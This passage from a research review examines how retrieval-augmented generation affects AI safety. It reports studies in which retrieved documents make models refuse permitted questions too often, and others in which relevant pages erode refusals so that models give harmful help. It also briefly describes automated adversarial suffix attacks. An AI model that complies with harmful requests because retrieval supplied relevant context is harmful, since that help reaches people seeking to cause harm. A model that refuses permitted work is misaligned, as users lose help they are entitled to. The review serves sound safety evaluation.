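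When given one passage, the models declined an average of 12 percent of the questions. Refusals were a much bigger problem in translation. GPT-4o-mini refused 78 percent of the Hadith translations when its instructions stressed ethics, and Phi-4 refused almost 60 percent when it had no general instructions. Sullutrone and colleagues suggest that safety training covers questions more thoroughly than translation, so models identify acceptable questions more reliably than acceptable translation requests.

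The 12 percent overestimates how often a user would meet a refusal. It leaves out the models that hardly ever refused, and it covers only passages the judge had flagged. Each model also made five attempts per prompt, and a prompt counted as refused if the model refused even once. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of refusal, 23 percent of prompts would count as refused.

*Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* controlled the documents more closely. Maskey, Dras and Naseem paired harmless and harmful questions with three, five or seven passages, and arranged harmless and harmful passages in 15 patterns. Their test set has 263 harmless questions and 232 harmful ones, in subjects such as medicine, chemistry and finance. How often harmless questions are declined depends heavily on the model. Llama-3.1-8B declined 53.4 percent of them and Qwen1.5-7B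 declined 4.7 percent.

Refusals generally fell in *COVER* as the number of passages rose from 1 to 20, but rose in Maskey and colleagues' study between three passages and seven, probably because the extra passages differed in content. Maskey and colleagues kept the pattern the same, so longer lists had more harmful passages. In *COVER*, many of the added passages were harmless, and each passage also got shorter to fit the models' limits. When the number of flagged passages in *COVER* rose, refusals rose too.

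Sullutrone and colleagues tried two simple remedies. Telling Llama 3 8B that the texts were historical and religious made no significant difference. Changing the general instructions had opposite effects on different models. A prompt that stressed ethics raised Llama 3's refusal rate from 0 to 100 percent on one task, while Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 refused less with any general instructions than with none.

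Maskey and colleagues instead changed the model's internal activity while it wrote. They averaged that activity over harmless questions that the model had answered, did the same for harmless questions that it had refused, and took the difference as a direction $v$. They then added a multiple of it at every word:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $h$ is the activity in one layer of the model and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Over-refusal fell from 53.4 to 4.3 percent in Llama and from 4.7 percent to zero in Qwen.

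These figures don't measure the main risk, which is that a push towards answering could also make the model answer harmful questions. The researchers claim to preserve legitimate refusals, but they don't report how often the model refused their 232 harmful questions after the change. They also chose the steering layer and strength by finding which settings produced the most direct answers on part of the test set. Some of the original refusals may have been correct. In 3 of the 15 patterns, every passage was harmful, and the model was told to use only the passages. If those passages didn't answer the harmless question, the model should have abstained, and steering it to answer would have produced an unsupported answer.

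### Can both errors fall together?

Models that make one of the two errors more often mostly make the other less often. Muhamed and colleagues report a correlation of −0.78 between the two error rates with one document. With ten passages, the rates in the table above give a correlation of −0.99, which means that the nine models differed mainly in how readily they declined and very little in how well they judged the evidence.

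Wrongly declining and wrongly answering can also rise or fall together. Five of the nine models made both errors more often with ten passages than with one document, because the evidence was harder to judge. A model that judges evidence better can therefore make fewer of both. With one document, Claude 4 Sonnet's rate of wrongly declining was 10 percentage points lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, and its rate of wrongly answering was slightly lower.

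Better instructions can also help. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a prompt describing when to abstain, and it raised abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models without a significant loss of precision, the share of abstentions that were justified. A model could not have achieved this by declining everything, because its precision would then equal the share of questions that are unanswerable. That share is 45 percent in the selection from AbstentionBench used by *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026).

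The most direct evidence comes from a training study by Tsvilodub and colleagues. They rewarded four small reasoning models for right answers and right abstentions, and penalised reasoning that continued after the model had worked out whether anything was missing. Abstention improved by 14.7 percent on average, the models kept their ability to answer, and their reasoning became 44 percent shorter. Trust-Align and RSRR, by contrast, made models decline many more answerable questions. But Tsvilodub and colleagues drew their training and test questions from the same two benchmarks, so the models may partly have learned to recognise how those benchmarks remove information. The gain has not been tested in a RAG system with ten passages, where the models in RefusalBench did worst.

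## Do models give more harmful answers when they retrieve documents?

In this section, a safer model is one that is less likely to give harmful help. Two studies from 2025 tested the same models on the same harmful requests with and without retrieval, and in both, most models were less safe with it. Many readers would naturally expect retrieval from a trusted document collection to make a model safer. If someone asks the hospital's system how to drug a person with Sorvadine, the leaflets don't explain it, so a model that answers only from the leaflets should decline. By that reasoning, retrieval would be risky only if the collection held something dangerous, like a toxicology report.

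### Eleven models and five paragraphs from Wikipedia

For *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) collected 5,592 harmful questions in 16 categories, such as malware, fraud and physical harm. A word-matching retriever picked five paragraphs from English Wikipedia for each question. Eleven models answered the questions without documents, with an instruction to use only the five paragraphs, and with permission to use both the paragraphs and their stored knowledge. Llama Guard 2, an earlier version of Meta's LlamaGuard judge, classified each answer as safe or unsafe.

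Allowing models to use stored knowledge made almost no difference, so the table covers only the first two conditions. Two LLM judges also checked whether the paragraphs themselves contained a harmful answer, and the researchers counted a set of five as unsafe if any paragraph did. They found that 94.7 percent of the sets were safe. The table gives the percentage of answers that were unsafe. Its second column is the average of the last two, weighted by the shares of safe and unsafe sets.

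| Model | No documents | With documents | Safe sets only | Unsafe sets only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 15.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.5 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.8 | 8.4 | 6.9 | 34.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.3 | 8.8 | 7.8 | 26.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3 | 9.2 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 12.8 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 3.5 | 13.7 | 11.7 | 49.2 |
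| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 8.7 | 22.0 | 19.9 | 60.3 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5 | 37.1 | 35.0 | 73.9 |
| Zephyr 7B | 38.5 | 38.8 | 36.7 | 76.9 |

Eight of the eleven models gave unsafe answers clearly more often when they retrieved documents. Llama 3 8B's unsafe answers rose from 0.3 to 9.2 percent of its answers and spread from 7 of the 16 categories to all of them.

Dangerous paragraphs were rare, but they made unsafe answers much more likely. For Llama 3 8B, 82 percent of the unsafe answers came from sets that the judges had called safe. The judges may have missed some dangerous paragraphs, since a paragraph counted as dangerous only if both agreed, but this is unlikely to explain the result. If truly harmless paragraphs had no effect on Llama 3 8B, and dangerous ones always had the effect shown in the last column, almost a quarter of the "safe" sets would have to be mislabelled to produce a rate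 of 7.9 percent.

The three exceptions have different explanations. Zephyr, a version of Mistral without safety training, was already so unsafe that adding documents changed little. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused nearly everything with and without documents, and its rate of harmful answers stayed at or below about 1 percent.

Gemma looks safe partly because it was bad at using documents. An and colleagues gave the models 445 ordinary questions with paragraphs that contained the answers. Gemma declined to answer 22.2 percent of the questions, while no other model declined more than 4.7 percent. Declining harmful questions at the same rate would have removed only about a fifth of Gemma's unsafe answers, too little to offset a rise like Llama's. But the paragraphs supplied with the harmful questions seldom contained the answer, so Gemma may have declined a far larger share of those questions.

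Documents did make one kind of attack harder. The researchers used software to search for strings of text that, when added to a harmful question, make a model answer it. Strings that worked on Llama 3 8B without documents mostly failed once documents were in the prompt. Strings found with the documents in the prompt worked better. However, adding a string to a question changed which documents the retriever returned, and the attack then worked less often.

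### How much of the rise is real?

Llama Guard 2 agreed with another safety judge 85 percent of the time, so the exact rates are uncertain. False alarms may be more common when the model has documents, because a page of facts about a dangerous subject is harder to grade than a refusal. But false alarms probably don't account for the whole rise, because An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that followed safe documents and found clear cases of harmful advice.

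Some of the 16 categories are also debatable, such as unauthorised legal and medical advice, tailored financial advice and political campaigning. Under a strict reading, the nurse's question about the largest dose of Sorvadine could count as harmful. An and colleagues themselves note that answering legal questions may be acceptable when the document collection consists of statutes. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left specialised advice out of RAG-Safety-Bench because it is often poorly defined and depends on context.

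Their results only partly agree with those of An and colleagues. All five models gave the most unsafe answers when a document contained the harmful answer. They answered 6 to 26 percent of the harmful questions correctly without documents and 41 to 91 percent with such a document. When the documents were on the same subject but lacked the answer, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-4 gave more unsafe answers than without documents, but Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Ministral 3 gave about as many or fewer. All five were safest with random, harmless documents, so the natural expectation holds when retrieval returns nothing relevant. Whether relevant but harmless documents make a model less safe seems to depend on the model, and perhaps on the questions and the judge.

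### Better answers and fewer refusals

In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) studied search agents built on GPT-4o-mini and four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. They tested each model without retrieval, with a Wikipedia search tool, and with two programs for searching the open web. An LLM judge scored the answers from 1 to 5.

With retrieval, Llama 3.2 3B answered ordinary questions better but refused fewer harmful requests. Its average score rose from 2.15 to 2.95 on questions about Wikipedia material, and from 3.30 to 3.59 with one program and 3.68 with the other on questions about web material. On SafeArena, a set of 250 harmful tasks for web agents, its refusal rate fell from 82 percent without retrieval to 65 percent with Wikipedia and to 61 or 62 percent with the web.

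The other models showed the same pattern. These are average refusal rates over all five models, with the two web programs combined:

| Requests | No retrieval | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, safety prompt | Web | Web, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 96.6% | 79.8% | 85.4% | 80.5% | 86.6% |
| SafeArena, harmful tasks | 84.2% | 63.0% | 72.4% | 60.4% | 72.8% |
| BBQ, stereotypes | 90.4% | 69.8% | 81.8% | 63.7% | 79.3% |
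| AIR-Bench, discrimination | 75.2% | 53.2% | 61.0% | 51.1% | 59.7% |

Yu and colleagues describe a steady decline in safety as models gain broader access to outside sources. But on these averages, most of the decline occurs when models gain access to Wikipedia. Access to the open web lowered refusals by a further 2 to 6 points on three of the sets and did not lower them on XSTest.

A model that refuses less often may not do proportionally more harm, because it can respond to a harmful request without giving real help. On XSTest, the average harmlessness score, where 5 is best, fell from 4.9 to about 4.5 with Wikipedia and 4.6 with the web. On SafeArena, it fell from 4.5 to 4.0 with Wikipedia and 3.8 with the web. A SafeArena response gets a 4 if it avoids the harmful task but doesn't clearly reject it, so part of the fall may come from refusals becoming less explicit. The averages don't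 measure how many responses gave usable help.

The results on bias are harder to interpret. The original BBQ questions describe a short scene, which a search engine cannot look up, so the researchers shortened them to questions that statistics can answer, such as "Are men or women more likely to be secretaries?" Their example of harm from retrieval is an answer about domestic violence that draws on Wikipedia and emphasises female victims. They concede that the statistics support this answer but say it may reinforce a stereotype. On such questions, keeping to the evidence can lower the bias score, and some of the answers that replace refusals may be accurate.

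The paper also compares the agents with "uncensored" versions of the open models, whose parameters had been edited to suppress refusals. Agents built on the ordinary models sometimes refused less often than these versions. With Wikipedia, for example, Llama refused 50 percent of the BBQ questions, while its uncensored version refused 74 percent without retrieval. This is less alarming than it sounds because the editing had often failed to remove the refusals. The uncensored Mistral, for instance, still refused 93 percent of the BBQ questions. Where the editing had worked, as with Qwen, the agents refused far more often than the uncensored model.

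The agent programs also add their own instructions to search, fetch and summarise, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the documents. An and colleagues controlled for this better by keeping their instructions nearly the same in every condition.

Yu and colleagues repeated the Wikipedia test with four sizes of Gemma 3 and found that retrieval reduced refusals less in larger models. On XSTest, the refusal rate fell by 31 percentage points in the 1-billion-parameter model and by 6 points in the 27-billion-parameter model. On SafeArena, it fell by 58 and 21 points, respectively.

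### Do safety prompts fail?

Yu and colleagues tried to restore the lost refusals with two extra instructions. Before searching, the model had to consider any ethical, legal or safety concerns, then either adjust the query or explain why it couldn't proceed. After writing its answer, the model had to check it for errors and ethical problems and revise it if necessary.

They conclude that such prompts "fail to prevent safety degradation", but their table supports a milder conclusion. The safety prompts raised the refusal rate in 50 of the 60 combinations of model, agent program and question set. On average, they restored about 46 percent of the refusals that retrieval had removed. Only two of the 60 combinations returned to the refusal rate they had without retrieval.

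The benefit varied a lot between models:

| Model | Lost refusals restored |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 39% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 29% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% |

Many of the individual changes are within the margin of error, which is often 5 to 10 points on each rate. Some rates fell. On XSTest with Wikipedia, for example, GPT-4o-mini refused 85 percent of the requests without the safety prompt and 76 percent with it. But 50 of the 60 changes were increases, and only about half would have been if the prompts had no effect.

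A developer could reasonably add such a prompt, since this takes little effort, but should not rely on it alone. The prompt might also increase over-refusal, as an ethics prompt did for Llama 3 in Sullutrone and colleagues' tests. All four question sets consist of harmful or biased requests, so the table can't show whether the agents refused harmless requests more often.

### Tests from 2026

The models in both studies are now old, and most were small. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) found a similar rise in eight open models with up to 32 billion parameters, though these too came out in 2024 and 2025. The models answered 320 kinds of harmful request, either directly or after fetching a relevant web page. Responses were scored from 1 for a safe refusal to 5 for full compliance. When the models fetched a page, their average score rose from 1.80 to 2.66, and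 the share of responses scoring 3 or more rose from 28.7 to 47.1 percent.

Nawal and colleagues found much smaller rises in some commercial models. With pages that argued against the harmful behaviour, the open models' scores had risen by 0.45. The average score rose by less than 0.1 for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, by 0.39 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and by 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Newer models appear in a test of 31 systems by Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SciHazard*. It has 2,400 questions about misusing science, in 12 disciplines, and 600 harmless questions that use the same alarming words. Each response gets a harm score of

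$$S = H \cdot R \cdot \frac{E + N}{8}$$

where $H$ is the severity of the hazard, from 1 to 5, and $R$ is 0 for a refusal and 1 otherwise. $E$ rates how workable the instructions are and $N$ how hard it would be to find and assemble the information from public sources, both from 1 to 4.

The table compares ordinary models with deep research agents, which search many sources and write a long report. DeerFlow and WebThinker are open programs that turn a model into such an agent. The last two columns give the average harm score of the responses that weren't refusals.

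| Model and agent | Refused, model alone | Refused, agent | Harm per answer, model alone | Harm per answer, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, o3 Deep Research | 82.2% | 45.0% | 3.37 | 2.93 |
| o3-mini, DeerFlow | 73.2% | 34.2% | 2.69 | 2.37 |
| o3-mini, WebThinker | 73.2% | 41.7% | 2.69 | 2.38 |
| DeepSeek-R1, DeerFlow | 53.7% | 25.8% | 2.90 | 2.19 |
| DeepSeek-R1, WebThinker | 53.7% | 12.1% | 2.90 | 2.87 |
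| Qwen3.5-35B, WebThinker | 64.9% | 59.2% | 2.80 | 2.77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini Deep Research | 58.0% | 63.1% | 2.33 | 3.01 |

The 2025 models (o3, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1) refused far less often as agents, but the two 2026 models did not. Qwen3.5's refusal rate fell about 6 points with WebThinker. Gemini's agent refused slightly more often than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its answers were more harmful. In DeerFlow, Qwen3.5 refused 88 percent of the harmless questions but only 52.5 percent of the hazardous ones, and its answers got nearly the lowest possible ratings, so that combination was probably malfunctioning.

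Much of the change in the older models was that they refused fewer questions of all kinds. On their own, o3 refused 17 percent of the harmless questions, o3-mini 35 percent and DeepSeek-R1 55 percent, but none of the three refused any when run as research agents. A research agent also differs from the plain model in its instructions and sometimes its training, so these comparisons don't show how much of the change came from the retrieved documents.

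Li and colleagues report that the research agents' average harm score, with refusals counted as zero, was 32 percent higher than that of ordinary models. The score for Gemini Deep Research looks wrong, however. It was published as 1.86, but the model's refusal rate and harm per answer imply about 1.11, which would reduce the difference to about 25 percent. The two groups also contain different models, so the paired comparisons are better evidence than the difference in averages.

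Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the developer's own test of Beam, a newer open model released in November. People wrote harmful requests in 15 categories, and about half of the requests tried to get around the model's safety training. Without search, Beam responded to 88.9 percent of all the requests by refusing or by turning the conversation to something helpful and safe. Adding search and browsing tools lowered that rate only slightly.

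These results suggest that the large losses of 2025 are avoidable, but the tests cover few recent models and none of the leading commercial models of late 2026.

### Could the person have found the answer anyway?

A harmful answer adds little danger if the person could have read the same thing in an encyclopedia, as is often the case. Indira Saravanan and Fraser built the full version of their benchmark from 987 harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia articles. For those questions, a RAG system mainly saves the person some searching.

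The unsafe answers in An and colleagues' study are harder to assess. In most cases, the five Wikipedia paragraphs the model saw did not contain the harmful answer, so the model must have adapted harmless material or used stored knowledge. The answer might still be elsewhere in Wikipedia. The judge decided whether an answer broke a policy but did not assess how hard the information was to find.

SciHazard uses the rating $N$ to measure how hard the information in an answer is to obtain, from 1 (easily available) to 4. The three commercial research agents averaged between 1.9 and 2.0, so the information in their answers was typically closer to the easily available end. Even so, an agent can collect scattered facts into one set of instructions, which takes skill and time to do by hand.

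Private collections could be more dangerous than the public sources used in these studies, Wikipedia and the open web. A hospital's toxicology reports or a company's internal security reviews may contain details that the person asking could not get elsewhere. RAG-Safety-Bench also leaves out questions about private individuals, on the assumption that Wikipedia contains no private information, but hospital records contain a great deal of it.

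## Why can harmless documents lead to harmful answers?

"Safety" in this section means not giving harmful help. Four explanations could account for the harmful answers that models give after retrieving mostly harmless pages:

- The pages contain the harmful answer after all.
- Long input weakens safety training, which mostly uses short prompts.
- Text on the subject of the request leads the model to use stored knowledge that it would otherwise withhold.
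- A model that has already fetched a page for a request is less likely to decline the request.

Experimenters can tell these explanations apart by changing the documents. Suppose someone asks the hospital's system how to drug a person with Sorvadine. If only the presence of the answer matters, the toxicology report is dangerous but the leaflet on side effects is not. If length matters, a long page about hospital parking should be as dangerous as an equally long leaflet. If the subject matters, the leaflet should be more dangerous than the parking page. If fetching matters, the leaflet should be more dangerous when the model fetches it in response to the request than when it is already in the input.

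### Documents with and without the answer

Indira Saravanan and Fraser designed RAG-Safety-Bench to make this kind of comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read Wikipedia articles and wrote harmful questions that the articles could answer. Five open models then answered 346 of these questions in four conditions: with no documents, with the oracle document (which contained at least part of the answer), with two or three on-topic documents that lacked the answer, and with up to three random documents on harmless subjects such as gardening. The researchers supplied the documents directly, so a model could not appear safe just because a poor retriever had missed the relevant document. Another model checked the documents and found that the oracle document fully answered 200 of the questions and partly answered the other 146.

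The table gives the percentage of responses that contained the specific harmful content of the reference answer:

| Model | No documents | Oracle | On-topic | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

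The safety judges flagged fewer responses than this, though oracle and random documents were again the extremes. The increase from no documents to the oracle document was generally largest for technical subjects, such as explosives, chemical weapons, drugs and cyberattacks, where a model is less likely to know the details already. So documents that contain the answer are one cause of harmful answers, even when they come from an encyclopedia.

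With on-topic documents, only Qwen became clearly more harmful than it was without documents. Phi-4's rate of harmful answers rose slightly but stayed very low. Qwen gave the reference answer barely more often than without documents, so much of the extra harm must have come from other dangerous content. In one case, Qwen refused a weapons question when it had no documents. With on-topic documents, it noted that they lacked the details but listed steps anyway. With random documents, it also noted that the details were missing, but it gave no steps.

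The low rates with random documents are evidence against length as the main cause, but weaker evidence than they seem. The prompt told the models to use only the documents, so a model given three pages about gardening had a reason to decline unrelated to harm. The researchers' labels confirm that refusals for lack of information became more common with on-topic documents and even more common with random ones. These refusals are abstentions rather than safety refusals, and they could disappear once the retriever finds a page with the missing information.

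The random documents could also be short. In one example that Indira Saravanan and Fraser published, the random documents totalled about 8,000 characters, compared with 34,000 for the on-topic ones. The oracle condition is better evidence about length. It produced far more harm than the on-topic condition in every model, even though it used a single document and the on-topic condition nearly always used three.

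### Long input

*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) paired 1,543 harmful instructions with related web text averaging 5,424 words. All 16 models tested responded safely less often with the text than without it. The rate of safe responses fell from 94.0 to 76.8 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 76.6 to 19.1 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 74.2 to 13.4 percent for Llama 3.1 8B.

The scoring exaggerates these drops because a case with long text counted as safe only if the model responded safely twice, once with the instruction before the text and once with it after. A model that was safe 75 percent of the time on each independent attempt would pass only 56 percent of cases, which is still far above 13 or 19 percent.

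To find out whether length or content was responsible, Lu and colleagues paired 400 of the instructions with random words, an unrelated document or the original related document, all of the same length. The four models tested, from the GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 families, were least safe with the related document and similarly safe with the other two kinds of text. But the Llama models' safety varied little among all three, which suggests that much of their drop in safety came from having a long text of any kind.

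The researchers then varied the amount of text, starting with the most relevant paragraphs. The GPT-4o models became much less safe with the first 500 words and changed little after that, while the Llama models kept becoming less safe as more text was added. Length therefore seems to matter for some models, but it doesn't explain why related text reduces safety more than unrelated text of the same length.

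At much greater lengths, added text can raise or lower refusal rates. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added up to 200,000 random tokens to harmful tasks for agents. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5 to 40 percent. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80 to 10 percent according to the abstract, but only to about half its starting level according to the results section. Neither change is good evidence about safety training, because both models also became much worse at harmless tasks, and Grok 4 Fast could not complete them at 200,000 tokens.

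An ordinary RAG system uses far less text. RAG-Safety-Bench supplied at most 36,000 characters, or roughly 9,000 tokens. An and colleagues found that one retrieved paragraph was enough to change a model's behaviour, though more paragraphs increased the risk. When Yu and colleagues moved from retrieving one document to repeated searches that returned ten documents each, refusals fell only slightly further. Length may be a bigger problem for research agents that collect dozens of pages.

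### Relevant and irrelevant web pages

Nawal and colleagues tested the effect of the subject more directly, in experiments they call AgentREVEAL. They matched 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real web pages. GPT-4 gave each page two ratings from 1 to 5, one for relevance and one for how much of what the request asked for it supplied. On the second scale, pages that oppose the request, such as safety warnings and fact-checks, rate lowest, and pages that provide everything rate highest. Eight open models then fetched a page and responded, and GPT-4o scored the responses for harm from 1 (a refusal) to 5.

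Four of the eight models belong to one family, Qwen2.5, so the average depends heavily on how that family behaves. The last two columns separate it from the others:

| Page the model fetched | All eight models | Four Qwen models | Other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.80 | 1.88 | 1.72 |
| Irrelevant | 1.72 | 1.92 | 1.51 |
| Relevant, opposes the request | 2.25 | 2.57 | 1.92 |
| Relevant, discusses the subject only | 2.73 | 3.17 | 2.30 |
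| Relevant, provides everything | 2.91 | 3.36 | 2.46 |
| *All relevant pages* | *2.66* | *3.10* | *2.23* |

Irrelevant pages left harm about the same as without retrieval, while relevant pages raised it in every model. Pages that only discussed the subject raised harm almost as much as pages that contained the requested information, which is hard to explain if the harmful content comes from the page.

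Nawal and colleagues call the 0.45-point rise with opposing pages the "Safe Source Paradox". The rise was 0.70 points in the Qwen family and 0.20 points outside it, and was statistically reliable in five of the eight models.

The figures for Qwen may be too high, because the paper's confidence intervals for the Qwen models all lie below the differences between its own averages. If the midpoints of those intervals are right, relevant pages raised Qwen's scores by about 0.77 instead of 1.22, and opposing pages by about 0.35 instead of 0.70. The other four models' figures are consistent. An error in the scores without retrieval would not affect the comparison between relevant and irrelevant pages, which doesn't use those scores.

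The page ratings are also imperfect. When human annotators disagreed with them, they mostly differed by one level, often over pages that warned against something but still included practical details. Some pages in the "opposes" and "discusses" groups may therefore have contained part of the answer. Each level also used different pages, which could differ in length or apparent authority.

In a further experiment, irrelevant text did not weaken models' refusals even when they were free to ignore it. Six models fetched an encyclopedia article about bicycles and then received the harmful request, with no instruction to base the response on the article. They averaged 1.74, compared with 1.80 without any page. As in RAG-Safety-Bench, a model might do little harm with an irrelevant page because the page gives it nothing to work with, but this result makes that unlikely to be the whole explanation.

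### The models in both studies

RAG-Safety-Bench and AgentREVEAL share three models. Two kinds of page in AgentREVEAL resemble RAG-Safety-Bench's on-topic documents, because they are about the subject but are not supposed to provide the answer:

| Model | RAG-Safety-Bench: on-topic documents, compared with none | AgentREVEAL: no page | Opposing page | Page that discusses the subject only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
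| Gemma 3 12B | No clear rise | 2.02 | 1.97 | 2.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No clear rise | 1.76 | 1.93 | 2.15 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Clear rise | 1.97 | 2.90 | 3.62 |

In both studies, Qwen2.5 7B is much more susceptible than the other models. *COMPASS* (2026) also tests this model on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, and reports a harmful-response rate of 25.2 percent for the model alone and 46.7 percent with basic RAG.

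Opposing pages had no reliable effect on Gemma or Llama, in line with RAG-Safety-Bench, but pages that merely discussed the subject raised both models' scores by about 0.4.

The difference probably comes from the tasks. RAG-Safety-Bench asks for particular facts and tells the model to use only the documents, so a model that follows instructions will decline when the facts are missing. AgentREVEAL asks for a response "based on the content", and many of its requests ask for written content, such as misinformation or harassment. A model can write a false news story after reading a fact-check, without any fact that the page lacks. AgentREVEAL's five-point scale also records partial compliance, which a verdict of safe or unsafe may miss.

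Llama's results in AgentREVEAL are the least reliable of the three. In 47 percent of cases, Llama issued another tool command instead of answering in prose, and the judge scored those commands along with ordinary responses.

### Where the harmful content comes from

An and colleagues read a sample of harmful answers that models gave when the documents were harmless, and found two patterns. Some models reused harmless information for a harmful purpose, for example by turning a description of a police method into advice on evading it. Others added knowledge from their training, although the prompt told them to use only the documents.

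Nawal and colleagues looked for stored knowledge in Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, using 100 requests for each model. They first suppressed each model's refusals and asked for the same content without a page, to sample what it already knew. For cases in which an opposing page had led to a harmful response, they then measured whether that response shared more words with the page or with the sample. It shared more with the sample in 11 of 14 cases for the 7B model and 10 of 11 for the 14B model.

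This is weak evidence, because two responses to the same request are likely to use similar words wherever their content comes from. Better evidence comes from the 14B model's scores with opposing pages, which averaged 4.15 on requests it could already answer when its refusals were suppressed and 2.25 on the rest. The relationship remained after the researchers controlled for the model's score on each request without a page. It was weak in the 7B model.

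They then changed the words on the page. GPT-4o rewrote opposing pages so that neutral placeholders replaced the terms connected with the harmful subject, but the warnings and the sentence structure stayed. The table gives the probability that each model's response began with a word typical of a refusal:

| Page in the input | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 92% |
| Opposing page | 18% | 30% |
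| The same page without the subject's terms | 65% | 81% |
| Unrelated page of the same length | 77% | 79% |

An opposing page removed most refusals, and deleting the subject's terms from it restored most of them. The models fetched the unrelated page in the same way, and it was just as long, so neither fetching nor length can explain most of the drop in refusals in these two models.

The measure is crude because it counts openings as common as "I" and "As". Nawal and colleagues also chose cases in which the page had already raised the harm score, which makes the drop larger than it would be for an average request. Their counts are inconsistent too. They report 50 such cases per model, but an earlier step found only 26 and 28 in the pool they drew from.

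The experiment is fairly convincing evidence that the page's subject triggers the change, at least in Qwen, but it does not prove that the subject works by making the model draw on stored knowledge. Yu and colleagues suggest instead that retrieved text shifts the model from judging a request to summarising information. That explanation would also predict less harm from irrelevant pages, which contain nothing useful to summarise. Both processes could operate together, and no experiment has yet separated them.

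### Fetching before or after the request

AgentREVEAL also varied how the page reached the model, while keeping the page itself the same:

| How the model received the relevant page | Average harm score |
|---|---|
| Fetched after the harmful request | 2.66 |
| Pasted into the prompt with the request | 2.47 |
| Fetched first, with the request in a later message | 2.44 |
| *No page* | *1.80* |

Fetching the page before the harmful request arrived lowered the score in seven of the eight models, by 0.22 points on average. That is about a quarter of the rise that relevant pages caused, so most of the effect remained.

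Nawal and colleagues attribute the difference to "commitment bias", meaning that a model is less likely to refuse once it has acted on a request by fetching a page. They considered whether the extra message just gave the model another chance to decline. In six models, a harmless greeting before the usual request lowered the score by 0.10 points, while fetching the page first lowered it by 0.29. Adding trivia questions between the page and the request made little further difference.

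The order of the text could also explain the result. The page came last in the model's input when the model fetched it after the request, but the request came last in both of the safer arrangements. A model may attend more closely to a harmful request, and so be more likely to refuse it, when no long page separates the request from the response. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed to repeat the request after the fetched page.

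The results in *COMPASS* also suggest that fetching has a small effect. Qwen2.5-7B's harmful-response rate was 49.2 percent as an untrained search agent, 2.5 points higher than with basic RAG on the same harmful requests. However, an agent chooses its own searches, so the two conditions differed in more than timing.

Fetching documents before reading the request raised average accuracy across seven models from 68.5 to 85.0 percent on 94 trivia questions, so it did not make the models less useful. A system that answers questions about a document the user has already selected could easily work this way, but a search agent could not, because it needs the request to determine what to search for.

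### Commercial models

Nawal and colleagues repeated both comparisons on six models that they accessed as commercial services, using only pages that opposed the request:

| Model | Change in score from having an opposing page | Extra harm when the fetch comes after the request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +0.09 | +0.07 |
| o4-mini | +0.07 | +0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet (3.5, then 3.7) | +0.07 | +0.26 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +0.39 | +0.08 |
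| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.61 | +0.31 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.22 | −0.37 |

Most of the shifts are small. Without a page, Claude averaged 1.00, which means it refused every request, and o4-mini averaged 1.08. With an increase of 0.07 from there, nearly all requests are still refused. DeepSeek-V3 was more harmful when it fetched the page first, the opposite of what commitment bias predicts.

The first column also leaves out requests for copyrighted text, which make up a quarter of the full set. Opposing pages greatly reduced compliance with those requests in four of the six models, and including them would have brought the average change in those four to about zero or below. Leaving them out is reasonable because the pages discussed copyright enforcement rather than the requested work. But the open models' averages include these requests, so their 0.45-point rise is not directly comparable.

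These models date from 2025 or earlier. Most showed only small changes, consistent with the previous section's results for newer systems, in which retrieval no longer caused large losses of safety. Susceptibility to relevant pages appears to depend on how developers train a model rather than being an unavoidable result of retrieval.

### Relevance and usefulness

Documents that contain the harmful answer are the clearest danger. Relevant text without the answer also adds risk, very clearly in Qwen and less consistently in other models, and the timing of retrieval may add a little. Length alone is a poor explanation for harm in ordinary RAG, although it may contribute in Llama and in systems with much longer inputs. In most of these cases, a harmful request becomes more dangerous because the retriever found pages on the right subject.

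That makes it hard to avoid the trade-off by changing the documents. In RAG-Safety-Bench, models used the same ability to extract both ordinary and harmful answers from oracle documents. The models were safest with random documents, but a system that retrieved those would be useless to the nurse.

Nawal and colleagues tried to make the pages safer without losing what was useful in them. The table gives the share of responses that scored 3 or more, averaged over six open models:

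| Input | Responses scoring 3 or more |
|---|---|
| No page | 22.2% |
| Full page | 46.9% |
| The five passages that best match the request | 45.4% |
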